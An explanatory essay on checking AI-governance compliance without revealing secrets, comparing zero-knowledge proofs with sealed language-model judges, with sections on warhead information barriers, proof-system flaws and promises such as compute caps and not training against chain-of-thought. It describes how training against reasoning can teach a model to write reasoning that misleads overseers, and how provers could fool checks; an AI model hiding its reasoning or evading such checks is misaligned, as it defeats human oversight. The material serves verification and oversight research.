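# AI judgments and zero-knowledge proofs as ways to check compliance without revealing secrets

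## The problem of showing compliance without showing the evidence

Verification is how parties to a rule check whether the others follow it. In AI governance, the rule might limit how much computation a developer uses to train one model, or forbid a particular way of training it. The evidence is in files that the developer keeps secret: its source code, logs and model weights (the billions of numbers that make up a trained model). Two methods could let others check compliance without seeing these files. One is the zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic technique that can convince another party that a precisely stated claim is true without revealing anything else. In the other, which is newer and less exact, both sides agree on a language model, let it read the files in a sealed setting, and receive only its verdict. The methods differ in which claims they can check and what cheating they can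 miss, and some recent designs combine them.

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues call the party that tries to demonstrate its compliance the prover and the party that examines the evidence the verifier. In the cases covered here, the prover holds confidential material that the verifier is not allowed to see. Under many agreements, each state would be prover and verifier at once.

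### Why an honest party refuses inspection

Honest parties also have reasons to keep their files closed, so a refusal to open them is not strong evidence of cheating. A state that shows inspectors its weapons also shows them what those weapons can do and where they are weak. Harack and colleagues treat this conflict between transparency and security as the central political difficulty for some AI agreements. One of their historical cases is Saddam Hussein, who kept obstructing United Nations inspectors because he feared they would expose how his security apparatus worked, which foreign powers could then use to attack his regime. Another is the Biological Weapons Convention. One of the main reasons it has no formal verification protocol is that effective inspections would have reached into the civilian biotechnology industry, possibly including its trade secrets.

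AI developers are in a similar position. Harack (2026) notes in *AI Verification* that companies fear losing the insights behind their competitive advantage, and states fear that rivals will find weak points in their industrial or military systems. The difficulty already comes up in voluntary disclosures. OpenAI found that some of the programs that score its models during training had been reading the models' written reasoning, and it shared a draft account of the error with Redwood Research, an outside safety group. Redwood's report, *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, accepts most of OpenAI's analysis. But whether the error did damage depended partly on how much of this training OpenAI had done, and OpenAI left that figure out because it was commercially sensitive. The reviewer also judged that the account would not persuade a reader who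 suspected OpenAI of selective reporting.

An agreement can make refusing to cooperate an offence in itself. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) cites nuclear non-proliferation, where the other parties can presume that an uncooperative state is in violation. But a prover is unlikely to agree to such a clause unless it has a way to cooperate that it finds acceptable.

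### What a warhead inspection lets out

Nuclear arms control has faced this problem for decades. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, describes how thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left the gate. Watching trucks reveals little about how a missile works, but measuring a warhead could reveal its design. Unrestricted access to warheads would also breach the Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to the UK-Norway Initiative (2010) in *Research into the Verification of Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement*, so a state that keeps the treaty has to limit inspectors' access to the warheads they came to check.

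The usual answer is an information barrier, a device or procedure that examines secret material and reveals only an agreed result. Britain and Norway designed one together, each built a prototype, and tested both in a mock inspection in Norway in June 2009, using a cobalt-60 source in place of the warhead material. A germanium detector recorded the gamma radiation coming from a sealed container, and software compared the recorded energies with those of the declared material. A green light meant the declared material was present, and a red light meant it was absent or there was too little of it. The device then deleted its data.

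The parties have to settle beforehand what earns a green light. Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, distinguish two approaches. An attribute check tests for agreed properties, such as a minimum amount of plutonium. A template check compares the object with a reference measurement from an item that both sides accept as genuine, for example a warhead that the inspectors saw come off a randomly chosen missile. Glaser, Barak and colleagues (2020), in *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, reduce the template to twelve numbers, one count of gamma rays for each band of energy. If Tᵢ is the template's count in band i and Nᵢ the count from the object under inspection, the device computes

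χ² = Σ (Nᵢ − Tᵢ)² / Tᵢ

and passes the object if the result stays below an agreed threshold. With the threshold at 30, a genuine item fails about once in a thousand measurements. The inspector sees "pass" or "fail" and never the twelve numbers.

Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026) observe in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* that a barrier moves the problem of trust from the warhead to the device. The host must be sure that the device leaks nothing, and the inspector must be sure that it has no hidden switch that lets the host turn a failing result into a pass. Kütt and Glaser reported in 2019 that thirty years of research had not produced a system that satisfied both sides. They proposed using hardware too simple to hide anything, an Apple IIe computer, whose processor has 4,237 transistors and was designed before anyone imagined this use for it.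 Kowitt and colleagues went further and used no digital electronics in the signal path. Their barrier consists of roughly 500 ordinary components that inspectors can X-ray one at a time, and the sensitive raw signal passes through only 15 of them. They concede that someone could still slip in a tampered part during fabrication or shipping.

Barrier designers have thus spent years making the device between the two parties smaller and simpler. Putting a language model there makes the barrier far more complex. The parties can confirm that they are running the weights they agreed on, but they cannot inspect billions of weights the way they would inspect 500 resistors and capacitors.

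### The tools

Software has one clear advantage over a human inspector, as Harack stresses. Nobody can make an inspector forget what they have seen, but a program's writers can make sure that it keeps and transmits only what the job requires, and both parties can read the program in advance.

The simplest tool is the hash, a short string of fixed length that serves as a fingerprint for a file of any length. The same file always gives the same hash, and there is no practical way to recover the file from its hash or to construct two files with the same hash. Glaser and colleagues use a hash to stop the host from swapping templates. The host stores the template on a punched card. In the first session, the inspection system reads the card, displays its 128-character hash, and then tests the card against a genuine warhead. At every later inspection, the inspectors compare the displayed hash with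 the one they wrote down, and the two differ if the host has changed the card.

A hash used in this way is a commitment, which fixes a file's contents in advance without revealing them. According to *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026), a commitment must be hiding, meaning that it reveals nothing about the contents, and binding, meaning that its maker cannot later open it to different contents. A bare hash can fail at hiding when the file has few plausible contents, because an observer can hash every guess and look for a match. For this reason, Glaser and colleagues reserve 208 of the card's 512 bits for arbitrary padding. Commitment schemes generally mix in a random number that the owner keeps secret.

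A zero-knowledge proof can also show that the committed file has some property. In an example from Luck and colleagues, an insurance company wants to show an auditor that the model behind its claim decisions is accurate on data of the auditor's choosing. The company commits to the model and proves the accuracy figure, and the auditor learns nothing else about the model. Someone must first write down an exact mathematical relation between the public claim and the private model that a computer can check. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) adapted the idea for warhead verification in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, using neutron beams and non-electronic detectors to confirm that two objects were identical without revealing their shape or composition.

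A model judge is a language model that reads the confidential material and returns a verdict from a short fixed list, such as "compliant", "violation" or "cannot tell". It is like an information barrier with a language model in place of the detector. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (2025) proposes the general arrangement, in which a capable model serves as the trusted third party. This is attractive because nobody has to turn the question into mathematics. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, give the example of someone who wants to know whether the symptoms in a doctor's note fit stable angina but may not read the note, which another person holds. The question has no ready formula, but a model can answer it from the text.

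The model has to run somewhere, and neither side will trust the other's computer. A trusted execution environment is a sealed region of a processor that hides its memory from all the other software on the machine, including the operating system. It can also produce an attestation, a signed statement of which code it has loaded. Duddu and He describe the steps. The verifier sends a fresh random number, called a nonce. The hardware hashes the loaded code and signs the hash and the nonce together with a secret key that the hardware protects:

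σ = Sign(Hash(code), nonce)

The verifier checks the signature σ with the matching public key and checks that the hash belongs to the agreed program. The nonce stops the prover from replaying an old attestation from when it did run the right program. All of this assumes that both sides trust the chip's manufacturer.

### Two promises

Suppose a developer makes two promises. Promise A is that none of its training runs uses more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Promise B is that it trains no model against the text of the model's own reasoning.

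Baker and colleagues use a rule of the same form as A, a cap of "fewer than X operations", as an example of what an agreement might contain. Checking it means grouping the logged computing jobs by training run, adding up the operations in each group and comparing each total with the limit. Only the grouping is tricky. Harack and colleagues warn that a developer could split a large project into a thousand smaller workloads. If each used 2 × 10^22 operations, every job would look harmless, but the project would total 2 × 10^25, twice the limit. Once the agreement specifies which jobs belong to one run, any two people with the same log will get the same answer.

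Promise B takes more explaining. Many current models write out their reasoning, the "chain of thought", before they answer. In reinforcement learning, a program called the reward function scores each attempt at a task, and training shifts the model toward attempts that score well. If the reward function scores only the answers, overseers can search the reasoning for signs of planned misbehavior. If it also scores the reasoning, training may teach the model to write reasoning that scores well, which would make the reasoning a worse guide to what the model will do.

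Developers break this rule by accident. In its April 2026 risk report on the model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had let reward code see the reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes, all of them involving computer use through a graphical interface, office tasks, or a small set of science and mathematics problems. The error had also affected two earlier models. Such a mistake would not show up in any figures, so someone has to follow the text that the training code passes to the reward function, whatever the programmers named it, and recognise part of it as reasoning. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* estimates that reading 100 random samples of the reward function's input would probably have caught the error, if the reader knew what to look for.

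The same piece suggests an automatic test that changes only the reasoning and checks whether the score moves. Part of B could then be checked by measurement. The test would not settle what counts as reasoning, since, as Redwood Research also notes, Anthropic's models sometimes reason in the answer itself. It also would not settle what counts as training "against" reasoning. Anthropic reports, as a second exception to its practice, that filters with access to the reasoning screened some of the example transcripts used for training. Whether discarding a transcript because of its reasoning violates B depends on the purpose of the promise. Andersson Sundén and colleagues see a similar shift in AI inspection generally, from checking whether a substance is present to judging whether a capability is dangerous.

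Both methods depend on the examined material being real and complete. A zero-knowledge proof can show that the entries in a doctored log were added up correctly, and an AI judge can accurately assess the wrong code. Neither method can rule out these failures by itself. Warhead inspection has the same limitation. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) notes that the value of every template measurement "hinges on the authenticity of the template". Baker and colleagues therefore treat the search for undeclared computing as a separate task that needs other methods, such as sensors in data centres and whistleblower programmes.

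### What to ask of each method

A comparison has to start with what each method can check. Promise A seems suited to a proof and promise B to a model judge, but a proof may also work for B if someone finds an exact claim that covers most of what B is meant to prevent.

The soundness error of a proof system is the highest probability with which any cheating prover can get a false claim accepted. For a model judge, testers can measure a false-accept rate, the share of real violations in a given test set that the judge passes as compliant. Both figures describe wrongful acceptance, but only the soundness error covers tricks that nobody has thought of.

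A verdict must also be checkable later if one side disputes it. The same files should produce the same result a week later, and an auditor who was not present should be able to establish how it was reached.

The last difficulty is that secrets can leak in both directions. Even a one-word verdict reveals something about the files, and a verifier who may ask many questions can combine the answers to learn more. The verifier may also have secrets to protect. Harack points out that a test for knowledge of biological weapons may itself contain such knowledge, and that a prover who has seen the test can prepare its files to pass it.

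## What a zero-knowledge proof guarantees and on what conditions

Anyone can check an ordinary mathematical proof line by line, but it usually reveals more than the truth of the theorem. For example, the simplest way to prove that a road map allows a tour through every town exactly once is to show the tour. *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1989) shows that some claims can be proved without revealing any of this extra information. It uses a looser definition of proof, in which the verifier asks the prover random questions and has a small chance of accepting a false claim.

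### Completeness, soundness and zero knowledge

Completeness means that if the claim is true and both parties follow the protocol, the verifier always or almost always accepts.

Soundness limits what a dishonest prover can do. For every false claim x and every strategy P* that a prover might use,

Pr[the verifier accepts x after talking with P*] ≤ ε

where ε is the soundness error. Because the bound holds for every strategy, the verifier does not need to know what program the other side is running, as Goldwasser and colleagues remark. It only has to trust the randomness of its own coin tosses.

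Zero knowledge protects the prover by ensuring that the verifier learns nothing beyond the truth of the claim. The definition makes this precise with a simulator, a program that receives the claim but not the secret and produces a transcript of the whole conversation that no efficient program can tell from a real one. Since the verifier could have run the simulator without the prover, the verifier gains nothing more from the real conversation. Such a simulator must exist for every efficient verifier, including one that breaks the rules to try to trick the prover.

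An example from the same paper shows why dishonest verifiers matter. A number is a square modulo x if it is the remainder when some z² is divided by x. For a large x whose factors are secret, nobody knows a fast way to recognise squares. A prover who can recognise them wants to show that a certain number y is not a square. The verifier secretly flips a coin n times, each time using the result to choose between sending a random z² and sending a random z² multiplied by y. The prover has to tell which of the numbers are squares. If y is not a square, the prover can do this easily. If y is a square, everything the verifier sends is a square, so the prover can only guess the coin flips and has a 2^-n chance of getting them all right.

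An honest verifier learns nothing from the answers, because it already knows them from its own coin flips. But a dishonest verifier could send the number 42 and find out whether 42 is a square, which it may have been unable to compute. The protocol is therefore sound but may not be zero-knowledge, and Goldwasser and colleagues had to design a more careful one.

### Proving that one knows a 3-colouring

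A graph is a set of points, with some pairs joined by lines called edges. A 3-colouring gives each point one of three colours so that no edge has the same colour at both ends. A colouring of a large graph can be very hard to find but is easy to check. *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity* (Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, 1991) showed how a prover who has a colouring can convince a verifier of this, over repeated rounds, without revealing the colouring.

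1. The prover shuffles the three colours at random, so that everything red might become blue, for instance. It then commits to the new colour of each point separately. The paper compares this to putting each colour in a locked box.
2. The verifier picks one edge at random.
3. The prover opens the two boxes at the ends of that edge.
4. The verifier checks that they contain two different colours, and rejects if they do not.

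The parties repeat this many times, with a fresh shuffle each time so that the verifier can't collect the colours two points at a time. Every opened pair is then just two different colours in random order.

Now suppose that the graph has no 3-colouring. However the prover fills the boxes, at least one edge must be wrong. The prover filled the boxes before it knew which edge the verifier would pick, so the verifier hits a wrong edge with a probability of at least 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of edges. The same holds in every round, whatever happened earlier, so the chance of surviving k rounds is at most

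(1 − 1/|E|)^k

With 30 edges, a cheating prover has up to a 96.7% chance of surviving one round. That maximum falls to 3.4% for surviving 100 rounds. To bring it below 2^-40, about one in a trillion, the number of rounds k must be at least 40 ln 2 / −ln(29/30) = 817.8, so the parties need 818 rounds. Goldreich and colleagues prescribe |E|² rounds, or 900 here.

The simulator has no colouring. It guesses which edge the verifier will pick, puts two different colours in the boxes at the ends of that edge and a placeholder zero in every other box, then runs the verifier's program. If the program picks the guessed edge, the simulator opens the two boxes and keeps the round. Otherwise it erases the round and tries again. With 30 edges, it needs about 30 tries per round, or roughly 24,500 to fake all 818 rounds. Without seeing inside the closed boxes, no one can tell the result from a real transcript.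 A real prover cannot cheat this way, because it cannot undo a round after a live verifier picks a different edge.

The transcript therefore convinces only the verifier who took part. This is awkward for compliance, because an auditor who receives the transcript a year later cannot tell whether it came from a prover with a colouring or a simulator without one.

Compliance also requires slightly more than soundness. The claim "there is a log with this hash whose total is under the limit" is almost certainly true for any hash, since a vast number of possible files share each hash, even though nobody can find two of them. The prover therefore has to show that it *knows* such a log. The colouring protocol can show this too. If we could rewind a successful prover to the moment after it locked the boxes, ask about another edge, and repeat this until every box had been opened, the colours would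 form a complete colouring, so the prover must have had one.

A zero-knowledge proof for 3-colouring can be used to prove many other claims, because 3-colouring is NP-complete. NP is the class of claims for which some short certificate exists that a computer can check quickly, and a standard procedure turns any such claim into a graph that has a 3-colouring exactly when the claim is true. Goldreich and colleagues concluded that every claim in NP has a zero-knowledge proof, provided that secure encryption exists. That includes promise A, the cap of 10^25 operations per training run, once somebody has written it as an exact condition on a committed log.

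### From a conversation to a short file

This method is impractical for large graphs. A graph with a million edges would need almost 28 million rounds for the same 2^-40 chance of error, and each round needs a commitment for every point. Running all the rounds at once would save time but can compromise secrecy. Goldreich and colleagues could not show that a closely related protocol stays zero-knowledge when run in parallel, because its simulator would have to guess all the questions together.

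Modern systems begin with a circuit, a computation written as additions and multiplications modulo a large prime. In the notation of Scaramuzza, Quattrocchi and Tamburri (2025), in *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, the prover shows that it knows a secret w with

C(x, w) = y

Here C stands for the circuit. Both sides can see x, which goes into it, and y, which comes out. Their example is a citizen who proves that an income w is below a threshold x of $30,000 without stating the income. For promise A, x would hold the limit and the hash of the log, and w would be the log. The circuit would recompute the hash and check the totals against the limit. Some functions do not break down neatly into additions and multiplications, such as max(0, z), which many neural networks use. For those, the circuit refers to a table of permitted inputs and outputs.

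A cheating prover might get a single step wrong out of millions, and a spot check of a few steps would almost certainly miss it. The 3-colouring protocol has the same weakness, which is why it needs so many rounds. Many modern systems avoid it by encoding the whole computation in polynomials, so that a certain equation between them holds only if every step is correct. If even one step is wrong, the two sides of the equation agree at no more points than their degree. With a degree of about a million (2^20) and a prime near 2^254, a false equation passes a check at one random point with a probability of at most 2^20 / 2^254 = 2^-234. The prover commits to its polynomials before it learns the point, just as it locked the boxes before it learned the edge.

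The Fiat-Shamir transformation then removes the need for a live verifier. The prover computes each random challenge itself, as the hash of everything it has sent so far. It cannot choose a convenient challenge, because changing any message changes the hash. The result is a file that anyone can check at any time, including an auditor who arrives a year later. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual arrangement as three algorithms. The first derives a pair of public keys from the circuit, the second makes the proof, and the third verifies it, normally with far less computation than the second.

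Replacing the verifier with a hash also calls for a smaller soundness error, because a cheating prover can then retry in private. A live verifier would catch it the first time it failed. With a hash, the prover can fill the boxes, see which edges the hash selects, and start again if those edges would reveal the cheating. At a soundness error of 2^-40 per attempt, it would need around a trillion attempts, which a large computing cluster could manage. Designers therefore aim for an error closer to 2^-128, which would require 2,618 rounds for the 30-edge graph.

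Finally, short proofs are sound only against provers with limited computing power. In the protocol of Goldreich and colleagues, each commitment can open in only one way, so even a prover with unlimited computing power could not change a colour after committing to it. A short commitment to a long file lacks this property because many files must share the same commitment. It binds the prover only because finding a second file that matches it would take too much computing. Cryptographers call such a proof an "argument" when they want to be exact, though most people call both kinds "proofs".

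### What can still go wrong

The soundness theorem for a modern system puts a cheating prover's chance of success at, say, 2^-128, provided that certain mathematical problems are hard and that the hash behaves like a source of random numbers. It also assumes that the circuit expresses the intended claim and that the software implements the design correctly. The 2^-128 does not include the chance that one of these assumptions fails, which in practice is much larger.

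Mistakes in the circuit are the most ordinary kind of failure. Circuits calculate modulo a prime, so numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. Suppose a toy version of promise A uses the prime 1,009 and a limit of 50 operations. A developer has run two jobs, of 40 and 30 operations, for a total of 70. Before committing to the log, it adds a third entry of 989. The sum is now 1,059, which is 50 modulo 1,009, so the circuit accepts it. The circuit's author forgot to require that each entry be a plausible size, such as below 100. The proof itself is valid because every equation in the circuit holds.

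Serious bugs in deployed circuits are typically missing constraints like this one. Ordinary testing rarely finds them because honest logs pass with or without the extra check, so the system appears to work until somebody tries to cheat.

The software around the circuit can also fail. Suppose a programmer implements the hashed version of the colouring protocol but hashes only the graph, leaving out the commitments. The prover can then compute every challenge before filling any boxes, and for each challenge it needs to colour only the two points it will have to open, as the simulator does. If the programmer leaves out the claim instead, a prover may be able to make the proof first and then pick a false claim to fit it. Several teams have shipped proof systems with omissions of this kind.

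Some systems also depend on a setup step, in which somebody derives the public keys from a secret random number and then destroys the number. Anyone who keeps it can forge proofs. Zcash, a digital currency with private payments, had a related problem. Its developers disclosed in February 2019 that the published setup data had contained extra values that would have let someone prove false claims and create counterfeit coins. The mistake came from the research paper they had followed, and experts had overlooked it for years. The developers had already replaced the system and saw no sign that anyone had exploited the flaw, but they could not be certain, because a forged proof looks like an honest one and zero knowledge hides the evidence that would distinguish them.

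### A false statement with a valid proof

Careful programming does not remove one problem with the hash step. Security arguments for this step usually treat the hash function as a random oracle, an imaginary box that returns a fresh random answer to every new question, but a real hash function is a short public program. According to *How to prove false statements part 2* (2025), idealised models of this sort can give people confidence in schemes that are totally insecure in the real world.

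Cryptographers had known of such schemes for decades, but they were artificial and designed to fail. In 2025, Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov produced valid proofs of false statements in a standard system based on the GKR protocol. Roughly, they put the hash function inside the program that the proof is about, so the program can predict the challenge and prepare a wrong result that will pass it. Choosing a different hash function does not help, because the attacker can write a new program to match. They also showed that an attacker can rewrite an innocent program so that it still computes the same thing but comes with valid proofs of false outputs.

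The result matters to AI because, as Peng and colleagues note, many systems for proving neural-network computations build on GKR or similar protocols, which suit the networks' layered structure. People disagree about how worrying the result is. Bruce Schneier, in *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, calls the situations the result covers "highly contrived" and does not expect it to lead to practical attacks.

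That is reassuring when the circuit comes from someone with no reason to cheat. In a compliance check the prover has such a reason, and a cheating prover who was allowed to write the circuit would supply a contrived one. So the parties should agree on the circuit and publish its source before any proving starts. They should also be suspicious of a circuit that computes the same hash function that generates the challenges, but a flat ban would be too strict because some legitimate designs need this, such as proofs that other proofs are valid.

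### Attacks found with AI in 2026

Until recently, the hardness assumptions seemed the safest of the conditions. Many systems that produce short proofs rely on elliptic curves, where multiplying a point P by a number n is easy but recovering n from P and nP is supposedly infeasible. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement that researchers testing unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms.

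A day later the Ethereum Foundation, which supports development of the Ethereum blockchain, warned that the curve BN254 is no longer secure even against non-quantum computers. Abrams (2026), in *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak*, reports that the foundation urged users of Tornado Cash, a privacy tool that depends on the curve, to withdraw their money. The warning directly affects zero-knowledge proofs because BN254 is one of the curves that proof systems use most.

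The extent of the damage is less clear. *AI Elliptic Curve Weakness* (Stone, 2026) relays a *New York Times* report that the laboratories' discovery concerns elliptic curves and that, according to one source, only a weaker version of the standard seems to be affected. Neither laboratory has confirmed that BN254 is the curve in question. A few days earlier, the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda had read the US National Security Agency's advice as a sign that 256-bit curves in general may be broken, according to *Prince* (Constantin, 2026).

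Breaking the elliptic curve that a proof system uses mainly undermines soundness. The public keys of several popular systems contain the secret number from the setup, hidden only by the difficulty of the elliptic-curve problem. An attacker who can solve that problem can recover the number and then prove anything, so new proofs on that curve would be worthless as evidence. Secrecy holds up better, because several of these systems hide the witness with random numbers instead of relying on the curve. Old proofs would therefore still protect the developer's files. They would also keep some value as evidence if the verifier can show that it received them before anyone could have carried out the attack.

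Other proof systems avoid elliptic curves. Some need only a secure hash function, and no attack made public in 2026 breaks the standard hash functions. Others use lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions, which also underlie the new encryption standards meant to withstand quantum computers. In late November Anthropic published four papers on lattices that an internal research version of its model Claude had produced. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that three of them support the security of lattices, and that the fourth describes a new quantum attack on those standards that would take more operations than there are atoms in the universe. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had described attacks on a signature scheme called HAWK and on a shortened version of the AES cipher,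 neither of which affected any system in use.

AI has also found faults in the constructions that cryptographers build on these assumptions. In *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, Naskrecki (2026) had AI agents propose and test attacks on published schemes, then reviewed their findings. Eight schemes failed at their stated parameters or claims. One was a commitment scheme whose commitments can be opened to any message, so it is not binding. In all eight cases, the fault was in the construction, and the underlying hard problem remained intact.

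An agreement that relies on proofs should therefore specify in advance how the parties will switch to another proof system. Switching is easier if the developer committed to its logs with an ordinary hash function. Those commitments stay secure even if the elliptic curve behind the proof system is broken, so the developer can prove the same claims about the same files with a different system, as long as it has kept the files.

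## Which compliance claims are precise enough to prove

A proof system needs an exact claim, so someone must first write the rule as a predicate, a function that reads the files and returns true or false. If two competent programmers could write predicates for the same rule that disagree about some file, the rule is not yet exact enough. The predicate's running time also needs a limit, because the circuit that encodes it contains a fixed number of additions and multiplications.

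Within these limits, almost any computation can be proved. According to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025), a provider could answer an audit request by privately computing any function of its model or training data and publishing the output with a proof that it is correct. The hard part is finding a function that captures the rule's purpose.

### Promise A as a predicate

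Promise A caps each training run at 10^25 operations. Suppose the developer's log has one entry per computing job, which records the number of operations, the hash of the weights the job started from and the hash of the weights it produced. A job belongs to an existing run if it starts from weights that an earlier job produced. Every set of weights then has a running total:

T(weights produced) = T(starting weights) + operations in the job

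Fresh random weights have a total of zero. The predicate returns true if all of these hold:

1. The log matches the hash that the developer published.
2. Every operation count is a whole number between zero and an agreed maximum, which prevents the wrap-around trick from the last section.
3. Every job starts either from weights that an agreed random generator made or from weights that an earlier entry produced.
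4. No total exceeds 10^25.

This rule catches a developer who splits a large project into a thousand small jobs, because each job's total includes the total of the one before. Negotiators have to decide how the rule treats other cases. If a job averages the weights of two earlier models, the rule has to specify whether to add their totals, and how to avoid counting a shared ancestor twice. If a job trains on text that another model wrote, the rule has to specify whether the other model's operations count. A circuit can handle either answer.

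Promise A is easy to state exactly partly because it replaces a harder question. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest that an ideal agreement might allow a project only after international approval of its safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe. They analyse limits on training computation as a proxy because the field does not understand AI safety well enough to work with safety cases. Baker and colleagues add that even perfect verification of a cap would not show whether the cap addresses the danger that motivated it.

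### Three attempts at promise B

Promise B is that the developer does not train any model against the text of its own reasoning. A first attempt at a predicate might be that the reward function never reads the variable `chain_of_thought`, which a circuit can check by scanning the committed source code. But a developer can break the promise and still pass by renaming the variable to `notes`. Code that breaks the promise by mistake can also pass if the programmers called the variable `transcript` from the start.

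A broader rule would bar the reward function from receiving any text the model wrote before its final answer, whatever the variable is called. This would forbid harmless code, because many reward functions could reasonably take the whole transcript, remove the reasoning and score the rest.

The third attempt ignores how the authors wrote the function and requires every possible input to pass Redwood Research's test, in which changing only the reasoning must not change the score. Let R(p, c, a) be the score for a prompt p, reasoning c and answer a. The rule is that for every p and a, and for any two pieces of reasoning c and c′,

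R(p, c, a) = R(p, c′, a)

Renaming variables doesn't affect compliance with this rule, and a function that removes the reasoning before scoring satisfies it. Writing the rule as an equation also means negotiators have to decide borderline cases, such as penalties for rambling. The rule forbids these penalties because they change the score when the reasoning gets longer. To allow them, negotiators could require equal scores only when c and c′ have the same length. They would need further clauses for reasoning that appears inside the answer and for filters that discard transcripts.

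The remaining difficulty is proving that the equation holds for every possible input. A prover can easily show that it holds for particular episodes. The prover commits to the reward function and the training episodes, the verifier picks 100 episodes at random and supplies replacement reasoning for each, and the prover proves that the scores stay the same. Anthropic's error affected about 8% of its reinforcement learning episodes. If replacing the reasoning changes the score in each affected episode, the chance that 100 random picks miss them all is 0.92^100, or about 1 in 4,000. However, a reward function that reads the reasoning only when a rare phrase appears would probably pass this test. To cover every possible input, the proof has to be about the function's code.

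### What Rice's theorem rules out

A theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953 seems to make this hopeless. It concerns properties of what a program computes, rather than how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program has the property.

No program can correctly check promise B for every reward function. For any program Q, we can build a reward function that runs Q for as many steps as there are characters in the reasoning. If Q finishes within that time, the score is zero. Otherwise, it is the ordinary score for the answer. If Q runs forever, the reasoning never affects the score, so the function complies. If Q finishes after 5,000 steps, the score drops to zero once the reasoning reaches 5,000 characters, so the function breaks the promise. A perfect checker for promise B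 could therefore determine whether any given program ever finishes, which Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do.

The argument only applies if reasoning can be unlimited in length. Real models have a limit, so a checker could in principle try every possibility, but in practice there are too many. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or fragments of words), there are 10^5000 different pieces of reasoning that are 1,000 tokens long.

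Developers can still prove how some secret programs behave, because Rice's theorem applies only to a single checker that has to be right about all programs. A developer has to settle the question for only one program, and it can write that program so that the question is easy. For example, if the reward function receives only the answer, the equation obviously holds.

The theorem also applies to a model judge, because a language model is a program. Any model the parties agree on will misjudge some reward functions or fail to decide them. But the theorem does not establish how common these are. Ordinary programmers do not write reward functions whose scores depend on whether some other program ever finishes, so a model may guess well on their code.

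### Proving that a certificate exists

A checker can also avoid the difficulty by rejecting any program it cannot prove compliant. Taint analysis, a standard example, marks the reasoning and every value computed from it as tainted, then rejects the program if the final score is tainted. Renaming a variable does not remove its mark. This method also rejects some compliant programs, such as one that trims the reasoning from the transcript, because the text it keeps still comes from a tainted transcript. To avoid this, the developer would have to separate the answer from the reasoning before either reaches the reward code.

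The analysis produces a list of which values have marks. This list can serve as a certificate, since anyone with the code can go through it once and confirm that each mark follows from the ones before. The prover can do this in zero knowledge by showing that it knows a program s and a certificate c with

Hash(s) = h and Check(s, c) = accept

The verifier knows the published hash h and the checking program, Check, but sees neither s nor c. Finding a certificate may be hard, but Check only has to be simple and sound, meaning it never accepts a certificate for a program that lacks the property. This does not contradict Rice's theorem, because some compliant programs will have no certificate that Check accepts. A developer who fails to produce a proof may therefore still be compliant.

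Cryptographers have built systems of this kind. In 2021 Zhiyong Fang, David Darais, Joseph Near and Yupeng Zhang introduced zero-knowledge static analysis, in which a prover analyses a secret program without running it and proves the result. Their system took about half an hour to prove an analysis of a 2,000-line program. In 2024 Evan Laufer, Alex Ozdemir and Dan Boneh published zkPi, which proves that somebody holds a formal proof that Lean, a widely used proof checker, would accept. Formal proofs can cover cases that taint analysis rejects, for example by showing that the trimming function removes the reasoning. Writing such proofs used to require experts, who are scarce, but language models can now draft them.

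A large laboratory's training code is much harder to analyze than a 2,000-line program. Much of it is in Python, which lets a program construct new code while it runs, so a cautious analysis would have to reject a lot of code. An agreement could instead require developers to isolate the reward function in a small program, written in a restricted language, whose inputs are easy to trace. The parties would then need separate evidence that the training system used that program.

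### Rules that people have tried to turn into proofs

Systems built so far mostly prove narrower claims. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) presents ZKMLOps, a framework that runs existing proof systems as steps in an audit. In their example, a bank shows an auditor that its credit-risk scores came from the approved model and from approved input data, without revealing the model. The bank publishes a hash of the model and a hash that covers the approved inputs, and each proof refers to both.

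Tests of the framework covered only proofs that a model produced a given output. For a tiny model with 110 parameters, making a proof took about 0.6 seconds, more than 100,000 times as long as the prediction. Proofs for image-recognition networks with 0.4 to 3.5 million parameters all took just under eight seconds, because the software padded the networks to the same circuit size. Both proof systems tested rely on the curve BN254, which the Ethereum Foundation now considers insecure, but the framework lets an organisation switch to another system.

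Scaramuzza and colleagues claim only that the auditor receives evidence for a "well-defined computational statement". The auditor still has to decide whether that statement matches the legal requirement. The proof also covers a rounded copy of the model, so a credit score very close to a cut-off could fall on one side in the proof and the other in the live service. The bank may also run a different model for customers than the one it committed to, which is the one the proof covers. The paper cites Volkswagen's cars, which behaved differently during emissions tests than on the road.

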